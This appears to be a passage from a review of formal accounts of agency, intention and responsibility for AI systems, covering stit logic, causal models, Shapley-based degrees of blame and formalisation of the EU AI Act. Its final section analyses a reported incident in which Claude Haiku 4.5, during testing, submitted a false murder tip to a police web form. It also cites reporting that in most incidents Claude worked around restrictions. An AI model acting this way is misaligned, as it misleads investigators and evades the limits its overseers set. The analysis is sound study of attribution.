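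The choice of variables matters here, as it does for actual causes. If we omit a utility but include its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. If we omit a decision, it labels the decision's direct effects as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues use the same method to criticise a proposal for safer recommender systems. The proposal rewards the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. But such models usually come from data on past users. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would differ, and so would the predictions and the policy the system learns. The system would therefore adapt to the way it influences people, which suggests that the influence is more than a side effect.

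A reader of an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that nothing in the formalism determines which variables are mechanisms. A person can also change policy after a single event, which makes it harder to distinguish a lasting change from a one-off one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also criticise the need to label mechanisms by hand, and they object to the yes-or-no verdict. They propose a graded measure, based on how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

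Suppose there is no ice, and a mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal also gives this probability, and the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move averages

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50 .$$

The average for a random guess is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69.

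This measure needs no mechanism variables, but it depends only on what a system actually does. If we treat other sizes as the rock's options and blocking the pipe as its goal, the rock gets the highest possible score. Kenton and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier behavioural definition of agency. To rule out the rock, we need to know what would happen if the pipe were wider.

### Intention as an ingredient and as a reason

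Research on intention in stit logic began partly with criminal law. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) uses operators for action, knowledge and obligation to distinguish several kinds of guilty mind, such as acting knowingly and acting recklessly. *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (Broersen, 2011) adds intention, citing a textbook that lists five degrees of intent in American criminal law.

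The 2011 analysis distinguishes what agents objectively do, what they know or believe they are doing, and what they do intentionally, and considers axioms that connect the three. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, he destroys the car knowingly but not intentionally. Broersen weakens the knowledge requirement to cover actions that fail, and weakens it further to cover attempts.

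Others have represented intentions differently. *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (Bentzen, 2010) adds intentions and action types to stit logic. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), each intention is a set of moment–history pairs, roughly those at which the agent gets what they intend. Any two of an agent's intentions must overlap, so they cannot contradict each other. The agent must also have the same intentions in situations they cannot tell apart. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramirez Abarca, 2023) gives complete axioms for logics that combine intention with knowledge and action.

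In these logics, the modeller supplies the intentions. That may be acceptable for Bob, who can tell us why he started the fire, but it doesn't help us find out what a program intends.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues try to derive intention from causes and preferences. Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have no reason to prefer that action when another was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down a garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

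The formal definition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ from a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed. It looks for a set $Y$ of variables, and for each of them a set of *settings*, or contexts, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \ \leq \ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the expected utility of $\pi$. The right side is the expected utility of $\hat{\pi}$ if, in the chosen settings $W$, the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. Both $Y$ and the sets of settings must be minimal, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

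For example, a user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. A recommender system can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything addictive and otherwise only the genre they prefer. If the system always shows addictive content, its expected utility is 1. If it always showed the genre the user does not prefer, its expected utility would be 0, but guaranteeing that the user watches, whichever genre they prefer, would raise this to 1. The guarantee has to cover both preferences, so the system intends the user to watch in both cases. But if the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, guaranteeing that they "watch" while asleep adds no utility, so the system does not intend this.

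Ward and colleagues prove that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome is also an actual cause of it, at least in the agent's own model of the world. Their proof shows that the agent's decision is a but-for cause, which is a problem in the case of Paul and Ruth. Suppose each of them wants only an explosion. Neither press is a but-for cause, because the other press would have set off the explosion anyway, so under this definition neither of them intentionally causes it. A court that used the definition would have to acquit both of intentionally causing the explosion.

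### Testing trained systems for intentions

We cannot easily inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. A system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. As before, the sets of variables and settings must be minimal. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that maximises expected utility under every intervention and departs from an alternative policy only for a strict gain in expected utility.

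The paper first applies the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a videogame in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the character instead, the trained program still ran the character to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour when the coin was moved, so it did intend to get the coin.

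The next experiments used GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that is now several generations old. Ward and colleagues gave it a prompt with and without a statement that guaranteed some outcome, and compared the replies.

| Situation | Added statement | Change in the reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From urging the user to call for help to recommending aspirin | Intended the user to get help |
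| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | Stops hinting | Intended |
| The same task | The user mentions an apple | Keeps hinting at bananas | "Apple" not intended |
| The same task, but the user must say "monkey" first | The user says "monkey" | Moves on to "banana" | "Monkey" intended as a means |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | Intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

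The main text reports one dialogue for each condition, with no sample sizes or success rates. The researchers themselves judged whether a reply's meaning had changed. Replies can vary with the random seed and small changes in wording, so one changed reply is weak evidence. A stronger test would compare many replies to each prompt and include a control in which the added statement is irrelevant.

The last verdict in the table is implausible, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were about C-4 until the user said so, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make an explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the word "C-4" shifted the balance from being helpful to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and more samples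 would not help, because the added statement gave GPT-4 new information as well as guaranteeing an outcome.

The same worry applies to the ambulance example. Aspirin may be better advice for someone who is already getting help, whatever GPT-4 was aiming at before.

### An intention that is not a variable

Compagno and Zennaro (2026) argue in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* that intentions should not be variables in a causal model. In their main example, the weather $W$ and a heater $H$ both affect the temperature $T$ of a room, but neither affects the other. In the data, however, the heater tends to be on in cold weather, because somebody switches it on when the room would otherwise be cold.

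We could include this person in the heater's exogenous variable, but the model would then contain neither the person's aim nor an explanation of the pattern. We could instead add an endogenous variable for the intention, which depends on the temperature and affects the heater. But the heater affects the temperature, so the model would have a loop. The model would also treat the person as just another mechanism, so it would no longer separate how the room behaves by itself from how it behaves under someone's control. Dividing time into steps removes the loop, but requires data from several steps.

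Compagno and Zennaro also apply this criticism to models with decision and utility variables, such as those of Ward and colleagues. The criticism is less convincing for those models because they have no loops. Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing policies and do not need a variable for it.

Compagno and Zennaro's alternative is the *intentional intervention*, written $do^{\star}(X^{\star} = f(y))$. It uses two copies of the causal model with the same exogenous values. The first copy gives the value $y$ that the target variable $Y$ would have had without the agent. In the second copy, which represents what actually happens, the agent sets $X$ to $f(y)$. The arrow from $Y$ to $X$ runs from the first copy to the second, so there is no loop. The construction assumes the agent knows the causal structure and acts before the exogenous variables change.

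Compagno and Zennaro propose to detect agents by looking for a dependence that the causal model cannot explain. They simulated the heater with temperature $T = W + H$ plus negligible noise, where $W$ is 1 in warm weather. Without the agent, $W$ and $H$ are each 1 half the time. The agent sets $H^{\star}$ to 1 if $T$ would have been below 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. In 10,000 samples, the heater and the weather were independent without the agent and dependent with it.

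Working through the four equally likely cases shows a flaw in the example.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater with the agent | Room with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | off | cold | on | warm |
| Cold | on | warm | off | cold |
| Warm | off | warm | off | warm |
| Warm | on | warm | off | warm |

In the second case, the room would have been warm without the agent, so the agent turns the heater off and makes the room cold. The room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro do not require $f$ to be optimal, and their test still works here, but it detects that something responds to the temperature, whether or not the response achieves anything. A person who leaves a working heater alone would need a rule that also depends on $H$.

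A hidden common cause of the weather and the heater's setting would produce the same dependence, so to use this method we have to be sure that the causal model is right. The method also can't detect an agent that acts at random, or exactly as the system would have acted anyway, because such an agent doesn't produce this dependence.

Compagno and Zennaro find out what an agent is aiming at by intervening on the effects of its action. In their second simulation, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and the agent smokes if pleasure would be above a threshold. The agent's aim is pleasure, because setting pleasure to 0 stops it from smoking and removing the lung damage does not.

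This resembles the test that Ward and colleagues use, but a difference appears when pleasure is fixed at a high level. A person who smokes only for pleasure would then have no reason to smoke. The simulated agent would always smoke, because its rule depends on how much pleasure there would be without its intervention, and that amount is now always above the threshold.

### What stit logic could contribute

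The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* depends on the reference set, but the modeller has to choose that set. In the recommender example, suppose the only alternative to addictive content is to show users the genre they prefer. They would watch that too, so the alternative is just as good even without a guarantee that they watch. The system then no longer counts as intentionally getting users to watch, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A stit model must specify this set, because formulas about agency have no truth value until each agent's choices are listed. The list still needs evidence, such as the record of feasible actions that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

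Stit logic would also distinguish intending an outcome from guaranteeing it. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot surgeon performs a risky operation on a patient who would certainly die without it. If the patient survives, the surgeon intentionally caused the survival but did not see to it, since the operation could have failed. Sergot's chancy stit operator does apply, because the patient survived and the surgeon saw to it that survival was possible.

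| | Sees to it (dstit) | Intentionally causes it (Ward and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, who wants the explosion, while Ruth also presses | yes | no |
| The surgeon whose risky operation succeeds | no | yes |

We might fix Paul's case by varying the other agents' choices, as stit logic does. Paul would then count as intentionally seeing to the explosion if he sees to it and would have caused it intentionally for at least one of Ruth's choices. He meets this condition because he would have caused it intentionally if Ruth had held off, and she meets the corresponding condition. This definition would need testing on harder cases, and it does not cover the surgeon.

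In return, the causal accounts could give stit logic a reason to count some components as agents and not others, and a way to look for intentions in behaviour. Parts of this connection already exist. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can translate their diagrams of mechanisms into diagrams of games and back. Ward and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' notion of an agent and prove the link between intention and actual cause. Within stit logic, Broersen and Ramirez Abarca connect intention with action and knowledge.

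Nobody appears to have joined the two sides. Neither Ward and colleagues nor Compagno and Zennaro cite any work on stit logic. One could try to find the decisions with Kenton and colleagues' procedure, build a game from them with Kerkhove and colleagues' method, and evaluate stit formulas in that game. But the procedure may assign several decisions to one agent, while the game gives each agent a single variable and the definition of intention covers only one decision. In the car example, the procedure would also not classify the assistant as an agent unless the model included the engineers who would have redesigned it.

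## Attributing outcomes to AI systems and the people around them

Once we have settled which parts of a system act, we can ask who is answerable for the results. The candidates are usually an AI system's designers, its users and perhaps the system itself. Showing that one of them caused a harm is only part of the answer, because courts also ask what people knew, intended and should have done.

### Causing, knowing, intending and being obliged

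American criminal law recognises several grades of guilty mind. Ramirez Abarca lists them as Broersen presents them, from most to least culpable:

- *Purposefully*: the conduct is the person's conscious aim.
- *Knowingly*: the person is certain that the conduct will lead to the result.
- *Recklessly*: the person is aware of the circumstances and goes ahead, although a law-abiding person would have held back.
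- *Negligently*: the person is unaware of the consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware of them.
- *Strict liability*: the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

Broersen derived three categories of responsibility from these grades. *Causal* responsibility concerns who brought the outcome about, *informational* responsibility concerns whether they did so knowingly, and *motivational* responsibility concerns whether they did so intentionally. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) expresses all three in stit logic and gives each an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

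They write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$" and $I_i\varphi$ for "$i$ intends $\varphi$". $K_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds in every situation that $i$ cannot tell apart from the actual one. Ramirez Abarca's later thesis gives the following definitions, where $\Diamond$ again means "on some history through this moment".

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $[i]\varphi \wedge \Diamond[i]\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge \Diamond[i]\neg\varphi$ |
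| Informational | $K_i[i]\varphi \wedge \Diamond K_i[i]\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge K_i\neg[i]\neg\varphi \wedge \Diamond K_i[i]\neg\varphi$ |
| Motivational | as above, and $I_i[i]\varphi$ | as above, and $I_i\neg[i]\neg\varphi$ |

An agent is actively causally responsible for an outcome if the agent saw to it and could have prevented it, and passively responsible if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it.

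The 2022 version lacked the clauses about what the agent could have prevented. Its passive causal form required only that $\varphi$ was true and that $i$ did not prevent it. But nobody prevents what actually happens, so everyone would be passively responsible for all of it.

The added clauses solve this problem but clear Paul and Ruth completely. Each saw to the explosion, but neither could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, because the other might still have pressed. Ramirez Abarca describes the definitions as lenient on blameworthy agents and suggests weaker clauses for readers who want to be stricter. Alice and Beth are both passively responsible for Dan's death and neither is actively responsible, so these definitions do not distinguish between them either.

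People who did the same thing can deserve different amounts of blame, depending on what they knew and intended. In one of Ramirez Abarca's examples, a traffic officer holds up a stop sign so that children can cross the road, and a driver does not stop. In the first version, the driver carries on knowingly and intentionally. In the second, a terrorist in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family, so the driver carries on knowingly but without intending to. In the third, a hacker has swapped the functions of the pedals, so the driver presses the brake and speeds up. This driver could have stopped by pressing the other pedal, but not knowingly. The driver deserves less blame in each version than in the one before.

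Blame also depends on what the agent ought to have done. An agent *objectively* ought to see to something if all the best available actions, given the facts, would ensure it. The agent *subjectively* ought to see to it if all the actions that are best given everything the agent cannot rule out would ensure it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a third kind of obligation, based on the actions with the highest expected value.

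The difference between objective and subjective obligations matters in a well-known puzzle about trapped miners. The rescuers do not know which of two shafts the miners are in. Blocking the right shaft would save all the miners, blocking the wrong one would drown them all, and blocking neither would leave one dead. The rescuers have an objective obligation to block a shaft, but no subjective one. Ramirez Abarca concludes that they deserve less blame for leaving both open than they would if they had both obligations.

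When an agent fails to do what all three obligations require, there are four degrees of blame. Blame is lowest if the agent failed neither knowingly nor intentionally, higher if it failed intentionally but not knowingly, higher again if it failed knowingly but not intentionally, and highest if it failed both knowingly and intentionally.

To apply this to an AI system, the modeller has to say which situations the system can tell apart. The modeller can start from the system's inputs, because a program cannot tell apart two situations in which it has received exactly the same inputs. But it may still be unable to tell situations apart in the relevant way when its inputs differ, so the inputs set only an upper limit on what it knows.

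### When nobody is responsible, or several people are

Passive causal responsibility has the same condition as the counterfactual responsibility defined earlier: the agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses this condition to describe two problems with collective decisions. There is a *responsibility gap* when no single agent is responsible for a bad outcome, and *diffusion* when more than one agent is responsible for it.

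Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, which they credit to Halpern, two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. In the second, a death-row prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the state governor support clemency.

| First party | Second party | Two factories | Board and governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| pollutes or refuses | pollutes or refuses | fish die | prisoner dies |
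| pollutes or refuses | does not | fish live | prisoner dies |
| does not | pollutes or refuses | fish live | prisoner dies |
| does not | does not | fish live | prisoner lives |

If both factories pollute, either alone could have saved the fish, so there is diffusion. If the board and the governor both refuse, neither alone could have saved the prisoner, so there is a gap. Deliberative stit gives the opposite results. Neither factory sees to the fish's death, while the board and the governor each see to the execution.

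The same structures arise when an AI system and a human reviewer share a decision. If a harmful command runs only when both approve it, either could have stopped it, and blame can be shifted from each to the other. If the command is blocked only when both object, and neither does, then neither could have stopped it alone.

Making people decide in sequence can remove a responsibility gap. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team. The organisers disqualify the team unless Ann's costume is the same colour as Bob's or Charles's. If all three choose at once from three colours and no colours match, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match.

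If Ann chooses first and the others can see her choice, Bob and Charles could each have matched it, so there is diffusion of responsibility. If Ann chooses last, only she could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible. In the prisoner's case, though, choosing in sequence does not make either the board or the governor responsible. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board's agreement would not have guaranteed that the prisoner was saved, because the governor might then have refused.

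Jiang and Naumov also study how hard it is to check a decision procedure for these problems. A full table grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they describe each procedure with a formula. Ruling out gaps means showing that *for every* harmful course of events *there is* an action some agent could have taken that would have avoided the harm *for all* later choices by others. This task is complete for $\Pi_3$, the class of problems with this pattern of three alternating quantifiers.

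Ruling out diffusion needs only two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", and is complete for the class $\Pi_2$. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for both problems at once is also only $\Pi_2$-complete, although one might expect it to be at least as hard as checking for gaps.

These results apply to people and machines alike. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what an artificial agent does should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

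### Dividing responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Jiang and Naumov's definition requires a guarantee, which agents can rarely give when chance plays a part. Mu and Najib work with *concurrent stochastic games*, in which each joint move sets the probability of each possible next state. An agent's strategy may be random but depends only on the current state. In their example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. If it brakes, the first vehicle still fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6.

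Their definition of responsibility resembles the NESS test. Agent $i$ is responsible for $\varphi$ if there is a group $J$ without $i$ whose strategies make $\varphi$ certain only when combined with $i$'s. If neither vehicle brakes, both are responsible for the crash. But suppose the first vehicle drives on and the second brakes but skids into it. Nobody's strategies made the crash certain, so neither vehicle is responsible under this definition.

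Mu and Najib also define a degree of responsibility. Let $v(J)$ be the lowest probability of $\varphi$ that the agents outside $J$ could achieve while $J$'s strategies stay fixed. With $n$ agents, the degree for $i$ is

$$D_i = \sum_{J \subseteq Ag \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J)\big).$$

This is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among agents. It adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each agent the average amount by which adding that agent raises $v$.

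If neither vehicle brakes, $v$ is 1 for the pair, 0.6 for the first vehicle alone and 0.2 for the second alone. For the empty group it is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, the chance of a crash if both brake. The degrees are therefore

$$D_1 = \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64, \qquad D_2 = \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24 .$$

The first vehicle is more responsible because it was better able to stop. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided.

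If only the second vehicle brakes, the same calculation gives a degree of responsibility of 0.48 for the first and 0 for the second, so the first vehicle has some responsibility by this measure but none under the yes-or-no definition. However, the degree depends only on the strategies, so it is the same whether or not the vehicles collide.

Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable risk, that agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets 0. They also state, incorrectly, that an agent's degree never falls when we describe an avoidable outcome more broadly. Suppose Paul presses a bomb's only button and Ruth sets it to explode loudly instead of quietly. Each has degree 1/2 for the *loud explosion*, but for the *explosion*, Paul has degree 1 and Ruth has degree 0. These degrees are sensible, and the stated property would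 rule them out.

To calculate a degree, their algorithm goes through every group $J$ without $i$. It finds the lowest probability that the other agents could achieve against $J$'s strategies, does the same after adding $i$ to $J$, and adds the weighted difference to a running total. Finding each probability takes polynomial time. The number of groups doubles with every additional agent, but the algorithm stores only one intermediate result at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory.

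The degree can also guide decisions in advance. Mu and Najib subtract a multiple of it from each agent's expected payoff and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent would gain by changing strategy alone. They report no experiments. In their worked example, the vehicles brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625, but these numbers are unreliable because the formula behind them gives a crash probability of 0 when neither vehicle brakes. The probability should be 1, as in the earlier calculation.

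### Writing requirements that a program can check

One can also specify in advance who has to do what, rather than assigning responsibility after an accident. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) worked with Christoph Benzmüller to prepare the European Union's AI Act for automated reasoning. The Act places different duties on different parties, such as the providers and importers of high-risk AI systems, so a formal version needs to express what a particular agent ought to see to.

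Some duties apply only after somebody has violated another one. High-risk systems must comply with the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. With $\mathsf{O}_p$ for what provider $p$ ought to do, one could simplify it to

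$$(\mathsf{highrisk} \wedge \neg\mathsf{compliant}) \rightarrow \mathsf{O}_p\,[p]\,\mathsf{corrected}.$$

The formula leaves out what the provider believes. The words "consider or have reason to consider" cover both a provider that knows about the fault and one that ought to have known, a distinction much like that between acting knowingly and negligently. Lawniczak lists beliefs among the notions a full formalisation would need, but the experiments do not cover them.

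The experiments used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. A logic for conditional obligations worked well for parts of Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and for selected contrary-to-duty obligations. The software proved conclusions that should follow, such as a provider's duty to inform the authorities about a non-compliant system, and found countermodels to conclusions that should not follow.

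Adding agents was harder. Lawniczak first encoded a stit logic with time and obligations. The software proved most of the logic's axioms and refuted none, but its model finder could not confirm that the axioms were consistent. The model finder looks for finite models, and this logic has only infinite ones, because every moment has a later moment and no moment lies in its own future.

The alternative added a simple stit-like operator to the logic of conditional obligations and had two versions. The first had a separate obligation operator for each type of agent. It could express contrary-to-duty obligations, and the software found models with up to two possible worlds. The second used a single obligation operator that takes the agent as an input. It was more flexible but handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly, and the software found no model with more than one world.

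In both versions, the only axiom for the stit-like operator is that whatever an agent sees to is true. This is too weak to assign responsibility, because the axiom would still hold if we read "$i$ sees to it that $\varphi$" as "$\varphi$", and then every provider and importer would see to everything that happens. To tell who fulfilled a duty, we would have to add the agents' choices.

In *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym start from the components of a system and the rules that govern them. An intervention in their logic replaces a component's rule, whereas an intervention in an ordinary causal model fixes a variable's value. This suits software, because engineers usually prevent faults by changing a policy or a threshold.

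They apply the logic to a workflow that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model. The model drafts an answer, and a guard module blocks or passes it. An agent called the orchestrator controls retrieval, ranking, drafting and the use of tools, while a safety owner controls only the guard. The bad outcome is an unsafe draft that the guard passes:

$$\mathsf{bad} \ := \ (\text{draft} = \text{unsafe}) \wedge (\text{guard} = \text{pass}).$$

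Let $\theta$ be a new policy under which the guard blocks every unsafe draft. The requirement is $\langle\theta\rangle\Box\neg\mathsf{bad}$, where $\Box$ means "after every possible next step". This means that, once the safety owner has made the change, the system can reach a state from which no single step leads to the bad outcome.

This is weaker than saying that the outcome never happens. Chakraborty and colleagues obtain a lasting guarantee by assuming that the guard checks again at every step that can change the draft. But in their model each step updates only one component, so a safe draft can become unsafe while the guard is still at "pass" from the previous check. One could avoid this by adding a component that releases the answer only after a fresh check.

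The list of who controls what also helps with attribution. If the orchestrator could have adopted a drafting policy that never produces unsafe text, both the orchestrator and the safety owner could have prevented the bad outcome. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion. If no such policy was available, only the safety owner could have prevented the outcome.

The logic has its own definition of actual cause, which resembles Halpern and Pearl's. In one example, Chakraborty and colleagues test whether the retriever and the ranker caused an unsafe answer, while holding fixed the text that reached the language model. This is a poor choice because that text is the language model's only input in their workflow, so different retrieval could not have changed the draft while the text stayed the same.

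### A false tip to the police

A recent incident shows how these methods divide an outcome between an AI system and the people testing it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a false tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

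Anthropic described the incident in an October report. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the report says Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

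The following model is an illustration and comes neither from Anthropic nor from the literature. It has two agents, the testers and Claude, and takes it as given that the police page had come up. Let $A$ be 1 if the set-up allows Claude to submit forms, $S$ be 1 if Claude tries to submit the tip, and $F$ be 1 if the filter is set to catch such tips. Let $T$ be 1 if the site receives the tip and $N$ be 1 if investigators do. $A$, $S$ and $F$ depend only on exogenous variables, and

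$$T := A \wedge S, \qquad N := T \wedge \neg F .$$

In fact $A$, $S$ and $F$ were all 1, so $T$ was 1 and $N$ was 0.

| | Claude submits the tip | Claude does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up allows forms | site receives it (actual) | no tip |
| Set-up blocks forms | no tip | no tip |

Neither agent alone guarantees that the site receives the tip, but together they do. Both actions are but-for causes. Each agent could also have guaranteed that there would be no tip, so there is diffusion, and Mu and Najib's measure gives each a degree of 1/2.

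Canavotto's expected-result test requires a list of oppositions, and it seems reasonable to count blocking forms as opposing the submission of one. The site's receiving the tip is then an expected result of Claude's action, because it follows whenever nothing blocks the submission. Claude is therefore responsible. The tip's arrival is not an expected result of allowing forms, since Claude might have done something else, so the testers are not responsible. The same reasoning applied to Beth, although the testers did more than stand by, since they set Claude to work on randomly selected pages.

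These verdicts change if we model the order of events or treat Claude differently.

| | Who guarantees that the site receives the tip | But-for causes | Whose own action has this as an expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose in one step | only the two together | both actions | Claude |
| The testers choose first, then Claude | Claude | both actions | Claude |
| Claude follows a fixed policy of submitting whenever it can | the testers | both actions | the testers |

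In the last row Claude has no choice to make, so the testers are the only agents. Claude's training was over by then, which supports this row if we count a trained program as an agent only when it would adapt its policy. However, the page was random, so the testers could not guarantee a tip to the police when they designed the set-up. In Sergot's terms, they saw to it that there was a risk of one.

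The model also assumes that the testers could have blocked forms by technical means. An added instruction would have prevented the tip only if Claude had followed it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic says that in most of the incidents it reported, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

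According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. During the 72 days before the discovery, Anthropic did not knowingly leave the tip unreported, though one can ask whether it should have noticed sooner. It did know about the tip during the nine days that followed. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable". A duty to report a false tip promptly would be a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it arises only after somebody has sent one.

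Nothing in these accounts suggests that the testers wanted a false tip. Whether they were negligent depends on whether a reasonable tester would have foreseen that a program carrying out tasks on random pages might send false information through a form. Their list of forbidden actions shows that they had considered some harms, but not whether they had considered this one.

Claude's intention is less clear. Anthropic could investigate it by repeating the test on a private copy of the page. If Claude no longer submitted the tip when told that its task already counted as complete, that would suggest it had been trying to complete the task. If it still submitted the tip when told that the police already had the same information, that would suggest it had not been trying to inform or mislead them. Repeating the test many times with an explicit ban on forms would show how much difference the lack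 of that instruction made.
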